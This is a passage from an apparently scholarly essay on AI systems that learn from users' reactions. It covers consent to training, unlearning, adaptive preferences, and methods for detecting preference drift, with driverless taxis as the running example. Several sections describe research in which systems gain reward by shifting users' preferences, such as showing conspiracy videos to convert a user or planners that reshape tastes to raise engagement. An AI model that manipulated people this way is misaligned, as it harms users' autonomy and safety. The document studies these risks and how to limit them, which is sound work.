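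Children are a harder case because a parent can accept terms for a small child, but the child cannot understand that screaming when the car brakes provides data. Waymo offers accounts for riders aged 13 to 17 in eight areas, none of them in California, and children under 13 may ride only with an adult. Parents do not always follow these limits. The company's lawyer acknowledged at a California hearing that parents had used its cars to transport minors, according to Mass Transit's *Parents are letting teens ride in Waymos without an adult*.

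Companies differ in whether they train AI on young users' chats. King and colleagues found that Microsoft did not train on chats from signed-in users under 18, and that Google trained on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon did not describe separate treatment for users over 13, so they probably trained on their chats by default. OpenAI now lets parents decide whether chats from a teenager's linked account are used for training.

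Waymo's cars also record people who never ride in them. In the UK, passers-by can request footage from the cars' exterior cameras or have it erased, but they must give the exact place, date and time, so someone who didn't notice the car can't make a request. Chatbot users likewise write about friends and relatives who have no account and no way to object.

One answer is to train only on rides where everyone in the car has agreed, perhaps on their own seat screens. This is feasible, but it would skew the data. Suppose 60% of people agree, each deciding independently. The company could then use 60% of trips by one person, 36% of trips by two, and only 13% of trips by four. Its cars would learn mostly from solo passengers and might suit families poorly. Discarding only the reactions of passengers who had not agreed would lose less data, but the software would have to tell passengers apart reliably.

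### Withdrawing from a trained model

Companies differ in how they handle data when users withdraw consent. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, turning the setting off excludes new and previously stored chats from future training runs, but chats already used remain in runs that have started and in finished models. OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations after a user opts out, so it is unclear whether it may still train on old ones.

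Withdrawing consent can take a long time to have its full effect. Suppose a company starts training a model on January 1, releases it in April and keeps it in service for a year. If a user withdraws on January 2, a model that learned from that user's chats will stay in use for another fifteen months. If the company also trains the next model on the old one's answers, some of the influence could last even longer.

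Removing one person's influence exactly normally requires retraining the model without their data. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that takes less computation. The developer divides the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their predictions. To remove one person's influence, the developer retrains only the model that used their data. With twenty equal parts, that is about a twentieth of the work. However, each small model sees less data and may perform worse, and the method does not suit the single, very large models behind today's assistants.

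Under European law, withdrawing consent leaves earlier processing lawful, so withdrawal alone does not require a company to undo earlier training. This seems fair if the person gave valid consent and their data had a tiny effect among millions of others, but less fair if the company never had valid consent. In that case, regulators can go further. King and colleagues note that the FTC has made three companies delete the personal information they misused and the algorithms they developed from it, though it had not done so with a major developer of language models. The European Data Protection Board also says regulators may order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully. The risk of losing a whole model gives companies a strong reason to obtain valid consent at the start.

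None of this reverses the effect on the user. If someone becomes more confident because an assistant has agreed with them for three weeks, deleting the assistant's memory does not remove that confidence.

### People who know they are training a system

Clearer disclosure could change the behaviour that a system learns from. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* with a music player they had built. They told some participants that the recommendation algorithm relied mainly on likes and dislikes, and others that it relied mainly on how long they listened. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as often. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of all participants said they behaved strategically on real platforms too. Some ignored things they liked because they didn't want too many similar recommendations.

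A system that takes such behaviour at face value will wrongly infer that a listener dislikes a song when the listener only wants some variety.

People also change their behaviour when they know they are training a system that will serve others, so telling them about the training can itself change them. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, had participants play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other rejects the offer. Participants who knew that their choices would train an AI to make offers rejected more of the unfair ones, even though this cost them money and whether or not they stood to benefit from the AI later. When they returned for another session and were told that they were no longer training an AI, many of them kept up the habit.

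Companies have an incentive not to tell people how their reactions are used. Implicit feedback is valuable partly because people do not give it on purpose, so a company may fear that disclosure will make its data less reliable. If passengers knew that a car slows down when they tense up, one in a hurry might sit very still, and a nervous one might exaggerate their grip on the seat.

However, strategic behaviour also carries useful information. The listener who skips a favourite song is telling the system something about what to play next, which is often what the designer wants to know. The designer should offer a better way to say it, such as a button for "I like this, but play it less". People who rejected unfair offers in the ultimatum game may also have been showing how they think a fair system should behave. In both cases, the designer has to treat the signal as explicit feedback rather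 than as evidence of an unguarded preference.

People have less control over bodily signals than over clicks. A passenger cannot decide how much to sweat, so telling passengers about a skin sensor should distort its readings less than telling listeners how their likes are used distorts their clicks, although it might make some passengers nervous. A company therefore has less excuse for not disclosing that it collects bodily signals. It also has more reason to provide an off switch, because people cannot withhold these reactions themselves.

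### Agreeing to unknown changes

A company cannot tell people how its system will change them if it does not know. For example, Waymo could not warn riders that they may get used to driving close behind other cars, because nobody has measured how hundreds of rides in an adaptive car affect passengers.

Uncertainty alone doesn't make consent worthless. Patients who join a drug trial accept side effects that doctors cannot list completely, but they know that there are unknown risks, doctors monitor them, and an ethics committee can stop the trial. People who move abroad don't know how the new country will change them, though they at least know that they have moved. By contrast, people often don't notice an AI system's influence, as Glickman and Sharot found, and so have no occasion to reconsider.

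Companies could ask for consent again from time to time and show people how their behaviour or settings have changed. A car might display, "You now accept a gap of 1.4 seconds; a year ago it was 2.0. Keep it?" This would be more informative than a privacy notice, though by then the system may also have influenced the person's answer.

Asking people to agree to limits on what a system does may work better than asking them to agree to its effects on them. A passenger cannot predict whether they will get used to a car that follows others closely, but can understand a promise that the car will always stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Such promises are harder for the developer of an assistant to make, because there is no agreed way to measure how much flattery is too much.

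### Whether users owe their data

If good consent is so difficult, perhaps people should sometimes contribute without it. The best-known argument of this kind comes from medicine. *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (Faden, Kass and colleagues, 2013) is about health care systems that continually study their own patients' care in order to improve it. It lists seven obligations, most of which fall on clinicians and institutions, such as respecting patients, giving each of them the best care, and avoiding extra risks and burdens. The seventh falls on patients, who should contribute to the common purpose of improving care. Patients benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients' records, so it is fair to expect them to contribute too.

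The duty Faden and colleagues describe does not require patients to join every study regardless of risk. Without asking for each patient's consent, a hospital might use records it already keeps to compare two common blood-pressure drugs, but a trial of a new drug would still require that consent.

Some of the argument carries over to driverless taxis, whose passengers also benefit from strangers' earlier reactions. Opting out of training can even harm riders with similar wishes. Suppose 30 of 100 riders dislike close following. If half of them opt out but only a tenth of the other 70 do, the share who dislike it falls from 30% to 19% (15 of the remaining 78). The company's model would then underestimate the dislike, and its cars might follow more closely, even when carrying the riders who opted out because they dislike it. Those riders would therefore have a reason to contribute their reactions,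 to help others who share their preference.

The comparison with medicine is weaker regarding what companies owe in return. Hospitals have professional duties to patients and usually share what they learn. A taxi company owes its shareholders a profit and can keep its findings from competitors. Its customers have also paid for the ride, so it is less obvious that they owe anything more.

Facebook's experiment on emotions shows why many people would be reluctant to accept such a duty. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) described it in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some positive or negative posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether this changed what the users wrote. The effect was very small, with people who saw fewer positive posts using about one fewer positive word per thousand.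 The researchers argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they signed up.

Many critics found this absurd, since nobody had told the users about the experiment or let them decline. *PNAS*, which had published the study, issued a statement of concern about both points. It also noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules for research on human subjects. The effect was tiny, but Facebook could not have been sure of that beforehand, and an average is little guide to how the week went for someone who was already depressed.

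The legal scholar Michelle Meyer defended this kind of research. Companies often change their products for everyone without testing the changes, and people rarely complain. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found in 16 studies that people often disapproved of randomly comparing two policies even when they didn't object to giving everyone either one. This is a good reason not to treat every experiment as a scandal. If Facebook had adopted a gloomier feed for everyone, more people would have seen it, and no one would have learned how it affected them.

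Meyer's argument is strongest when both options are acceptable and the company wants to know which is better for its users, and weaker when the company wants to know how much they will tolerate. A taxi service that compares two safe braking styles might reasonably ask riders to contribute, as long as it tells them and lets those who object opt out. A service that shortens the gap to the car ahead until passengers flinch is using them to find the limit of what they will accept, and a general duty to help improve taxis would not cover that.

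## Which preferences count when the system changes them

The car has to choose a following distance for the next trip, whatever the rider agreed to in advance. That choice is harder if the car has changed what the rider wants.

Suppose Ruth commutes by driverless taxi on a motorway where a car needs a headway of at least 1.5 seconds to stop safely. The taxi keeps only 1.0 second. Ruth objects at first and would choose 2.0, but the taxi doesn't adjust. After fifty rides she likes 1.0 and is irritated when she gets a car that keeps 2.0. Unlike the imaginary passenger who stopped gripping the seat but still preferred 2.0, Ruth has changed what she wants.

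Sam commutes on the same road with another company, whose taxis keep 2.0 seconds. That gap is safe, but it frightens him at first.

| | Headway the taxi keeps | Wanted at first | Wants after fifty rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1.0 s | 2.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Sam | 2.0 s | 3.0 s | 2.0 s |

Simulator studies have found short-lived changes of this kind in drivers, but nobody has shown lasting ones in passengers.

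In the companies' records, both riders complained, stopped complaining and came to prefer a gap one second shorter. But Ruth lost a justified worry, while Sam lost an unwarranted fear, so a good rule for choosing the gap should distinguish between them.

### The earlier preference or the present one

The car could serve the preference each rider had at sign-up, even if that preference later changed. Ruth would get 2.0 seconds, and the company would gain nothing by wearing its riders down. But Sam would get 3.0 seconds, which he now dislikes and never needed.

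Serving the present preference respects the person who is in the car now. Sam keeps his 2.0-second gap and is happy. Ruth is happy too, but the distance is unsafe, and the company can cite her satisfaction to justify a gap she once objected to.

The philosopher Jon Elster explained the trouble with such satisfaction using the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, calls this adaptive preference formation. The fox stops wanting the grapes only because he is convinced he can't have them, yet if only satisfied wants matter, keeping them from him does him no harm. Elster also argues that if preferences adapted without limit, anything we did would satisfy them, so we couldn't use them to decide what to do. A taxi company whose riders adapted this way could keep any gap it liked and truthfully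 report that they were content.

This is a good reason not to rely on Ruth's contentment, but it doesn't distinguish her from Sam, who also stopped liking a gap that his taxi never offered.

### Preferences that harm the person

Philosophers who write about poverty face a similar problem, because people with few options may learn to want little. Martha Nussbaum, who discusses this problem in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), judges people's situations by what they can do and be, such as live in good health, rather than by how content they are.

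Serene Khader's definition of adaptive preferences also includes harm. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, such preferences are inconsistent with basic flourishing. People form them in conditions that don't favour flourishing, and might give them up after examining them and experiencing something better.

Ruth's preference arguably has all three features. It exposes her to the risk of a serious crash, she formed it in a car that offered nothing safer, and a month at 2.0 seconds might change her mind. Sam's preference lacks the first feature, because a 2.0-second gap does him no harm. The two preferences therefore differ under Khader's definition, although she developed it for poor and oppressed women, and a commute is a much milder case.

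Khader also warns against two mistakes. One is to assume that people who make the best of a bad situation like it, as a taxi company could with a rider who keeps quiet because there is no other taxi. The other is to treat an unfamiliar way of living well as deprivation, as the company could with a rider who enjoys brisk driving at a safe distance.

*Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) defends preference-based theories by arguing that their critics misunderstand what a preference is. On this view, a person who settles for the best of several poor options may still prefer something better, and is badly off for not having it. This defence covers the passenger who stopped complaining but still wanted 2.0 seconds, but not Ruth, who can have 2.0 seconds and finds it irritating.

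### Earlier and later selves

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies experiences that change the standards by which people judge them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* defines an experience as transformative if having it is the only way to learn what it is like, and if it also changes something central about the person, such as their core preferences. Falling in love for the first time is an example. Getting used to a headway is a much smaller change, but Ruth's earlier and present selves also judge the same ride by different standards.

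"Nudges" steer people's choices without removing any options. A popular test of a nudge is whether people judge themselves better off afterwards. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this test gives no unique answer for transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they chose.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future selves. In one example, a man values a child-free life at 12 and life as a parent at 8. If he adopts a child, he will value being a parent at 128. If his present self has a weight of 3/4 and his future self 1/4, becoming a parent scores 3/4 × 8 + 1/4 × 128 = 38, against 12 for remaining child-free. He therefore has reason to adopt, even though his present values alone favour remaining child-free.

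In a second example, a man slightly prefers being a parent both before and after adopting, but parenthood makes him value every life he could lead much less. Adopting scores 99 and remaining child-free scores 120, so under Pettigrew's method he should not adopt. Asking him before and after would not have revealed the problem, because he would have approved both times.

The method can be applied to Ruth with some invented scores:

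| | 1.0 s | 2.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth at first | 3 | 8 |
| Ruth now | 8 | 4 |

If her earlier self has weight *w* and her present self the rest, the totals are:

1.0 second: 3*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 5*w*

2.0 seconds: 8*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 4*w*

The longer gap wins if *w* is more than 4/9, ignoring any further change in what she wants. Because the result depends on the weights, a company that could choose them would in effect choose the gap. Pettigrew acknowledges that a person's weights are hard for others to discover and that many people have never set them.

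If Sam scored his two gaps as Ruth scored hers, the method would treat them the same, because the scores measure only how much each self likes a ride and not whether the gap is safe.

### What an informed rider would want

The car could instead serve the preference a rider would have after learning the facts and thinking them over. If someone explained stopping distances to Ruth, she would probably want at least 1.5 seconds, however relaxed she felt at 1.0. Sam would learn from the same explanation that his 2.0 seconds is enough. This approach distinguishes between the two riders without dismissing either one's present feelings.

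*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) sets out the limits of acting on informed preferences. This approach works when people change because they have learned something. But people also change by drifting, deciding to become different, or adapting to their surroundings, and their new preferences need not be better informed than the old ones.

Suppose a third rider's preferred gap shrinks from 2.5 seconds to 1.8. Both gaps are safe, so knowing about stopping distances wouldn't settle which preference the system should follow. Facts would help even less if a recommender had replaced someone's interest in gardening with one in cooking. A company would also have to guess what its customers would think if they were better informed, and it might guess in its own favour.

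### How the change came about

It may be better to judge how a preference changed. Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* argues that AI systems should neither change people's values illegitimately nor hinder legitimate change. Legitimacy here depends on the process, much as an election can be fair whoever wins. Ammann's provisional test is how far people direct the change themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it.

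In one of Ammann's examples, someone suspects that there is more to jazz than they can hear and spends weeks listening until they love it. Another person comes to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure. Both end up with the same taste, but only the first person was in charge of the change. A third person comes to love jazz after a recommender shows them many videos about it. Ammann finds this case ambiguous because the viewer didn't set out to change and a commercial algorithm chose the videos, but the pressure was much weaker than in the cult.

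Ruth's and Sam's cases are closer to the viewer's. Neither asked to change, and neither could adjust the gap. Both changes fail the test, even though Sam's was good for him. His would have been legitimate if he had asked for help with his fear, known what gap the car kept and had a button for more room. But Ruth could have gone through the same open process and still ended up liking an unsafe gap, so the process and the result have to be judged separately.

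Philosophers who write about manipulation often ask whether the influence is hidden. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he understood why he believed it, but Ruth might go on liking the short gap even after someone told her that she likes it only because she has ridden with it fifty times. Secrecy would make the company's conduct worse, but openness alone wouldn't restore her sound judgement of the gap.

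### Reward functions that change

Engineers need a version of these rules that software can apply. Standard methods train a system on one fixed reward function, which scores each thing it does. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use a whole family of them. Their setting has five parts:

- the states *s* of the outside world, such as the traffic;
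- the person's possible cognitive states θ, which include preferences, beliefs and moods;
- the actions *a* open to the system;
- the probabilities of the next *s* and θ, given the current ones and the action;
- a reward function *R*_θ for each cognitive state.

The system's actions can change θ, which changes how the person will score its later actions. Carroll and colleagues measure influence against what would have happened to the person if the system had done nothing.

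The setting is "normatively ambiguous" if no way of behaving is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The designers must then decide which ones count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
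| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores objections from before the change |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock people into old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on improving on that, and can still push people in bad directions |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Blocks welcome influence |
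| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring the future | Allows influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person | Someone has to pick the right version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Any version can block a change |

In one example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. It loses 100 points for the first one because he doesn't want to see it, but seeing it turns him into a believer, and the system gains 100 points for each one after that. With real-time reward, three steps earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, which is more than leaving him alone would earn. They also prove a more general result for people who have two possible reward functions and can be permanently changed from one to the other. If the changed person gives a higher average reward in the long run, a system that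 plans far enough ahead will have an incentive to cause the change.

Using the initial reward protects Bob only if he starts as a sceptic. If he is already a believer, the system is rewarded for keeping him one, even if he later has doubts. Asking him again from time to time what he wants may not help, because a believer will ask for more conspiracy theories, just as Ruth would now ask for 1.0 second.

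Serving people's initial wishes can also change them in ways they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant helps him become one, and he then hates being a poet.

ParetoUD is the most cautious objective. The system may act only if every version of the person would do at least as well as if it had done nothing. Among the actions that qualify, it must choose one that can't be improved for any version without making another worse off. If doing nothing meant keeping a 2.0-second gap, this would protect Ruth, because her earlier self would block anything shorter. But if it meant keeping a 3.0-second gap for Sam, his frightened self would also block the rides that cured his fear. The choice of comparison matters a lot because a moving car has to keep some gap, so there is no obvious way for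 it to do nothing.

None of the eight objectives works in every case, and Carroll and colleagues use another example to explain why. An AI trainer nudges a tired woman called Diana to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but once she has exercised, she is glad of it and wants more. The states, probabilities and rewards are identical to those in Bob's case. Many people would accept the nudge and object to what happened to Bob, but no formula that uses only those numbers can distinguish the two cases. Ruth and Sam could form another such pair. To tell them apart, the software would need information beyond their reactions, such as how long the car takes to stop.

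### The standard of a good driver

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should treat preferences as evidence and aim instead to meet a standard that suits its role and that the people it affects have agreed on. For example, a good assistant understands the values behind a person's requests and lets those values grow without manipulating them. When a choice is hard, it helps the person decide without pretending to know which option is best.

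A good taxi driver might slow down for a nervous passenger and explain that the gap is safe, but wouldn't drive too close just because a passenger had stopped minding. By this standard, Ruth's taxi must keep a gap of at least 1.5 seconds whatever she has got used to, and Sam can choose any gap of that length or longer. Within the safe range, his present preference could count for a lot, because getting it wrong would do little harm.

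People agree less about what a good adviser does than about what a safe driver does. A company that writes the standard for its own assistant may also serve its own interests, for example by defining the ideal assistant as one people use every day. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore want everyone with a stake to help negotiate the standards, but such negotiations would be slow, and companies would have an advantage because they have more lawyers.

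### Ordinary experience changes people too

The strongest objection to all this is that teachers, friends and restaurants also change what we want, and a human taxi driver who followed closely could have accustomed Ruth to it just as well. If we accept such change everywhere else, it seems odd to forbid it only in software. Pettigrew makes a related point about autonomy, that nobody chooses their own ends entirely by themselves, since people always start from a point that family, friends and the media helped to form.

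Intent matters. A company that shortens the gap to make riders more tolerant treats them differently from one whose cars happen to have that effect. But in the most common cases, probably, software learns to exploit changes in its users that nobody planned, which the recommender simulations showed can happen. A company that sees such a change in its data and carries on can no longer call the effect an accident.

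Companies also know much more than their customers do. A taxi company can compare Ruth's first ride with her fiftieth, and with the rides of thousands of other people, while she may not remember that she ever minded. Friends influence each other too, but each can usually see roughly what the other is doing. This reply supports a duty to show riders how they have changed. It is a weaker reason to forbid the change itself, since a company could be completely open and still keep an unsafe gap.

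Some influence is worse than other influence partly because it is harder to reverse. A restaurant's customers can go elsewhere next week, but someone who depends on one taxi company cannot easily return to another style of driving. Still, permanent changes aren't always wrong. Parents usually can't return to the values they held before they had children, and few would want to. It seems reasonable to ask for a way to reverse a change when the system, rather than the person, started it.

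Scale may be the best reply, though, because it would be odd to hold one taxi driver to the same rules as a company that drives half the people in a city.

A driver with bad habits affects only their own passengers, but a software update can shorten the gap in every car overnight, and after a year few riders may remember anything different. Pettigrew gives a similar reason for limiting nudges. When a government steers someone into a life that changes their values, the government's great power over that person is a bigger problem than the fact that someone else helped shape their values. A company that supplies most of a city's transport, or an assistant that a large share of the population consults, has some of that power too.

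### People outside the car

Ruth's earlier, present and informed preferences are all still only hers. Her car is following a van 28 metres ahead at 100 km/h, and the van's driver may be hurt if the car can't stop in time. That driver gave no rating, has no discomfort button and gets nothing from the ride.

Passengers' comfort can even conflict with safety. If a child runs into the road, the car should brake as hard as it needs to, although the passengers will hate it. A reward model trained only on their reactions would penalize the software for that stop. It would also learn less and less about danger to pedestrians as passengers got used to the car driving close to people.

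Adding other people's preferences to the total would help, but not enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which says that under certain assumptions a system serving several people should maximize a weighted sum of their utilities:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

A car that learns only from passengers gives everyone else's preferences zero weight. But weighting everyone equally could still let many small conveniences outweigh a serious harm. Suppose cars pull up closer to people at a crossing, and 1,000 passengers each gain 1 point from saving a few seconds. If this terrifies one pedestrian, who loses 500 points, the total still rises by 500.

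Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that some people should be able to veto what a majority wants. For example, copyright holders could reject an AI model that copies their stories even if most users would enjoy it. They base this on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, under which a principle is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it. By this standard, pedestrians could veto a rule that lets cars frighten them to save passengers a few seconds, but they couldn't veto all traffic, because rejecting it would be unreasonable.

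The same problem arises with assistants. When a user asks for advice about a quarrel, the other person never rates the answer, even though it may lead the user not to apologize to them.

A taxi company could try to take pedestrians into account by using its cars' exterior cameras to record when they flinch or step back. But some pedestrians would get used to the cars, and the most frightened would cross somewhere else. Limits on speed, distance and braking protect pedestrians without measuring how they feel, and the car can then follow its passenger's preferences within those limits.

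## Ways to detect and limit preference drift

After a company decides which changes in its users it would accept, it still has to find out which changes its system causes, preferably before release. In their 2022 paper, where a simulated planner learned to shift users' preferences, Carroll and colleagues also proposed a way to predict such shifts and train a recommender to avoid them.

### Predicting the shift before release

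The method has four steps:

1. A neural network learns from records of what earlier recommenders offered and what users picked. It can't observe preferences, so it estimates them, and training adjusts the estimates until they predict people's next choices well.
2. The software simulates the new recommender. It estimates a user's preferences, lets the recommender offer a list and draws a likely choice. That choice joins the user's history, and the cycle repeats.
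3. It compares the resulting preferences with a "safe" reference, such as how the user would have changed without interference.
4. Training penalizes the recommender for the difference.

Let *x*ₜ be the item a user picks at step *t* and *u*ₜ the user's preferences at that moment. Both are lists of numbers, and the item's value to the user, *u*ₜ·*x*ₜ, comes from multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. If *s*ₜ stands for the preferences in the safe reference, the size of the shift is the expected value of:

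*D* = Σₜ (*u*ₜ·*x*ₜ − *s*ₜ·*x*ₜ)

*D* is large when the items please the person the user has become much more than they would have pleased the person the user would otherwise have been. Carroll and colleagues use two references. One is the user's initial preferences, *u*₀. The other, *n*ₜ, is the preferences the same user would have developed with a recommender that picks items at random. Subtracting a penalty for each from engagement gives, after rescaling, an objective to maximize:

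Σₜ (*u*ₜ·*x*ₜ + ν₁ *u*₀·*x*ₜ + ν₂ *n*ₜ·*x*ₜ)

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the references count, and in the experiments all three terms counted equally. Suppose one video is worth 8 to the user now, 2 by their original preferences and 3 by the random reference, while another is worth 6, 6 and 5. A recommender that maximizes engagement picks the first video, but the penalized one picks the second, because its values add up to 17 and the first video's add up to 13.

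The table shows the results for 1,000 simulated users.

| | One-step learner | Planner | Penalized planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by the random reference | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced the planner's engagement by about 30%, to slightly below that of the one-step learner. The planner's high engagement without the penalty doesn't prove that users were better off, because the planner had learned to maximize engagement.

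These recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves, but a real company would have to train them on its learned model of users. The penalized planner still scored 15.52 when trained that way. The learned model was less reliable for detecting problems. It ranked the planners correctly, but it estimated 7.17 for an unpenalized planner whose true score was 3.36, so it missed much of the problem in the case that mattered most.

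The hardest part is finding a reference for comparison, because nobody observes how users' preferences would develop without the system's influence. Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare each user with someone who could see everything available and choose freely. They use a random feed instead, but that also influences people. It may bore them or introduce them to something they would never have looked for. In the simulation, users with random recommendations drifted in roughly the opposite direction from those with the planner. A taxi company couldn't use a random reference, because a car can't safely keep random distances from other vehicles.

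The method also assumes a known formula for how preferences lead to choices. The estimates stayed fairly accurate when the team used a somewhat wrong formula, but good predictions of clicks don't guarantee good estimates of preferences. The penalty applies to welcome changes too, unless the designers add them to the list of safe shifts.

Nobody appears to have tested this penalty on real users since 2022, but companies and researchers have tested several ways of measuring how real users change.

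### A group whose system does not adapt

A company can measure the effects of adaptation by withholding it from some people at random. When Twitter began to personalize its home timeline in 2016, it left out 1% of users, who continued to see posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021) compared this group, which had nearly 2 million daily active accounts, with users of the personalized timeline. Personalization increased the reach of politicians' posts, and in six of seven countries the increase was larger for the main right-wing party than for the main left-wing one. In Canada, the Conservatives' reach rose by 167% and the Liberals' by 43%.

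Those figures describe what people saw and don't show whether their preferences changed.

Even this group didn't show what Twitter would have been like without personalization. Its members followed people who used the personalized timeline and shared what they found there, which probably made the groups look more alike. The system also changed during the experiment, partly because Twitter used the results to improve its ranking. A taxi company would have less trouble with the first problem because taxi passengers influence each other less, but it would face the second if it kept updating its cars.

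Once a company has given everyone the adaptive system, it can't create the equivalent of a group that never had it by switching it off for some users. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users of X to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people completed the study. Switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching it off for people already using it had no detectable effect on these views.

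One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they went on following them afterwards. An experiment that only switched the algorithm off would have suggested that it had no influence. This may also help to explain why the Facebook experiments during the 2020 election found so little. (People had chosen their own feeds before the study, though, so the two sets of users may also have differed in how easily posts swayed them.)

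Comparison groups cost money. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes an experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair, in which 5% of customers saw popular products instead of personalized recommendations. The other 95% clicked more and were more likely to buy, so the retailer presumably lost sales during the test.

In *Better Feeds* (2025), an expert group at the Knight-Georgetown Institute proposes that platforms run such experiments continuously, each for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let independent auditors check them. The comparison group would be exempt from changes to the recommender's design, so the experiments would show how a redesign affected people over a year. But the old design would still adapt to the people in that group, so a company that wanted to measure the effect of adaptation itself would need a second comparison group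 with a fixed system.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose a taxi company gives half its test riders a car that learns from their reactions and the other half a car that always keeps a headway of 2.0 seconds. After some months, everyone chooses a gap in the same car. The company wants to be able to detect a difference of 0.35 seconds, which is how much drivers' headways differed after the short and long automated gaps in Leeds. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people in each group:

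*n* ≈ 16σ² / δ² = 16 × 1² / 0.35² ≈ 131

Here δ is the difference to detect and σ is the standard deviation of people's chosen gaps. This example assumes σ is 1 second. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ.

If a fifth of the riders drop out, the company has to recruit 164 per group. It should also try to test those who leave, since they may be the ones who most disliked the gap. If the company measures everyone's preferred gap at the start, and the first and last measurements have a correlation of 0.7, about 67 people per group are enough.

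Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many people. A difference of 0.1 seconds would require 1,600 per group. The Leeds researchers needed only 28 people because each person tried both gaps, but that design doesn't work well when exposure lasts months, since the first gap could affect how people respond to the second.

Detecting small shifts is expensive for outside researchers. *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that each participant in an independent experiment on social media feeds cost $60 to $65. By the same rule, detecting a shift as small as the one on X would take about 1,100 people per group, or over $130,000 at that price. A platform can include thousands more of its own users for almost nothing, so it can look for small changes far more easily than outsiders who want to check its claims.

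### The return test

While two groups use different systems, it is hard to tell whether they behave differently because of what they are getting now or what they got before. The return test separates these causes by giving both groups the same system again. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google used it to study whether people learn to ignore the ads on its search page. One group might see more ads than the other, typically for about three months. Then both groups get identical treatment, and any remaining difference in how often they click reflects a change in the people.

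To avoid waiting months for a result, Google added another group that gets the changed version for a single day, with new people every day. On any given day, the long-term group and the one-day group see the same kind of page, so any difference in their click rates comes from their different histories. This let Hohnhold and colleagues track the change as it happened. People's willingness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, much as the passenger's tolerance did in the model with recovery. The effects were strong on phones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search page by about half over two years.

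The return test is harder to interpret when the system learns from each person, because restoring the original settings doesn't remove what it has learned. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report an example from a Chinese short-video platform that tried to get people to go to bed. For about a week in 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform made a random group of users more likely to see a video of a celebrity telling them to sleep. It boosted at most one video per user. Late-night use rose by 14.75% compared with the control group, and it was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign.

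Luo, Yao and Zhang think that the results from those eight weeks reflect a change in the recommender, though someone who treated the period as a return test would conclude that the videos had changed people's habits. In their view, the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, and it picked this up from their reactions to the reminders. In the following weeks, it gave the treated group slightly more videos about games, anime and celebrities, and slightly fewer about books, cars and the news. Users also played a larger share of the videos they were offered, which could mean that the videos suited them better or that their tastes had changed.

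To separate these explanations, the platform could give a random half of each group a blank profile and stop the system from learning during the test. If the groups differ only when they keep their old profiles, the system has changed, but if they still differ with blank profiles, the people have. For a taxi company, this would mean putting all the riders with blank profiles in cars with the same fixed gaps and no stored preferences. These riders would temporarily lose a car that had learned to suit them, so the company should restore their old profiles afterwards.

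### Asking people directly

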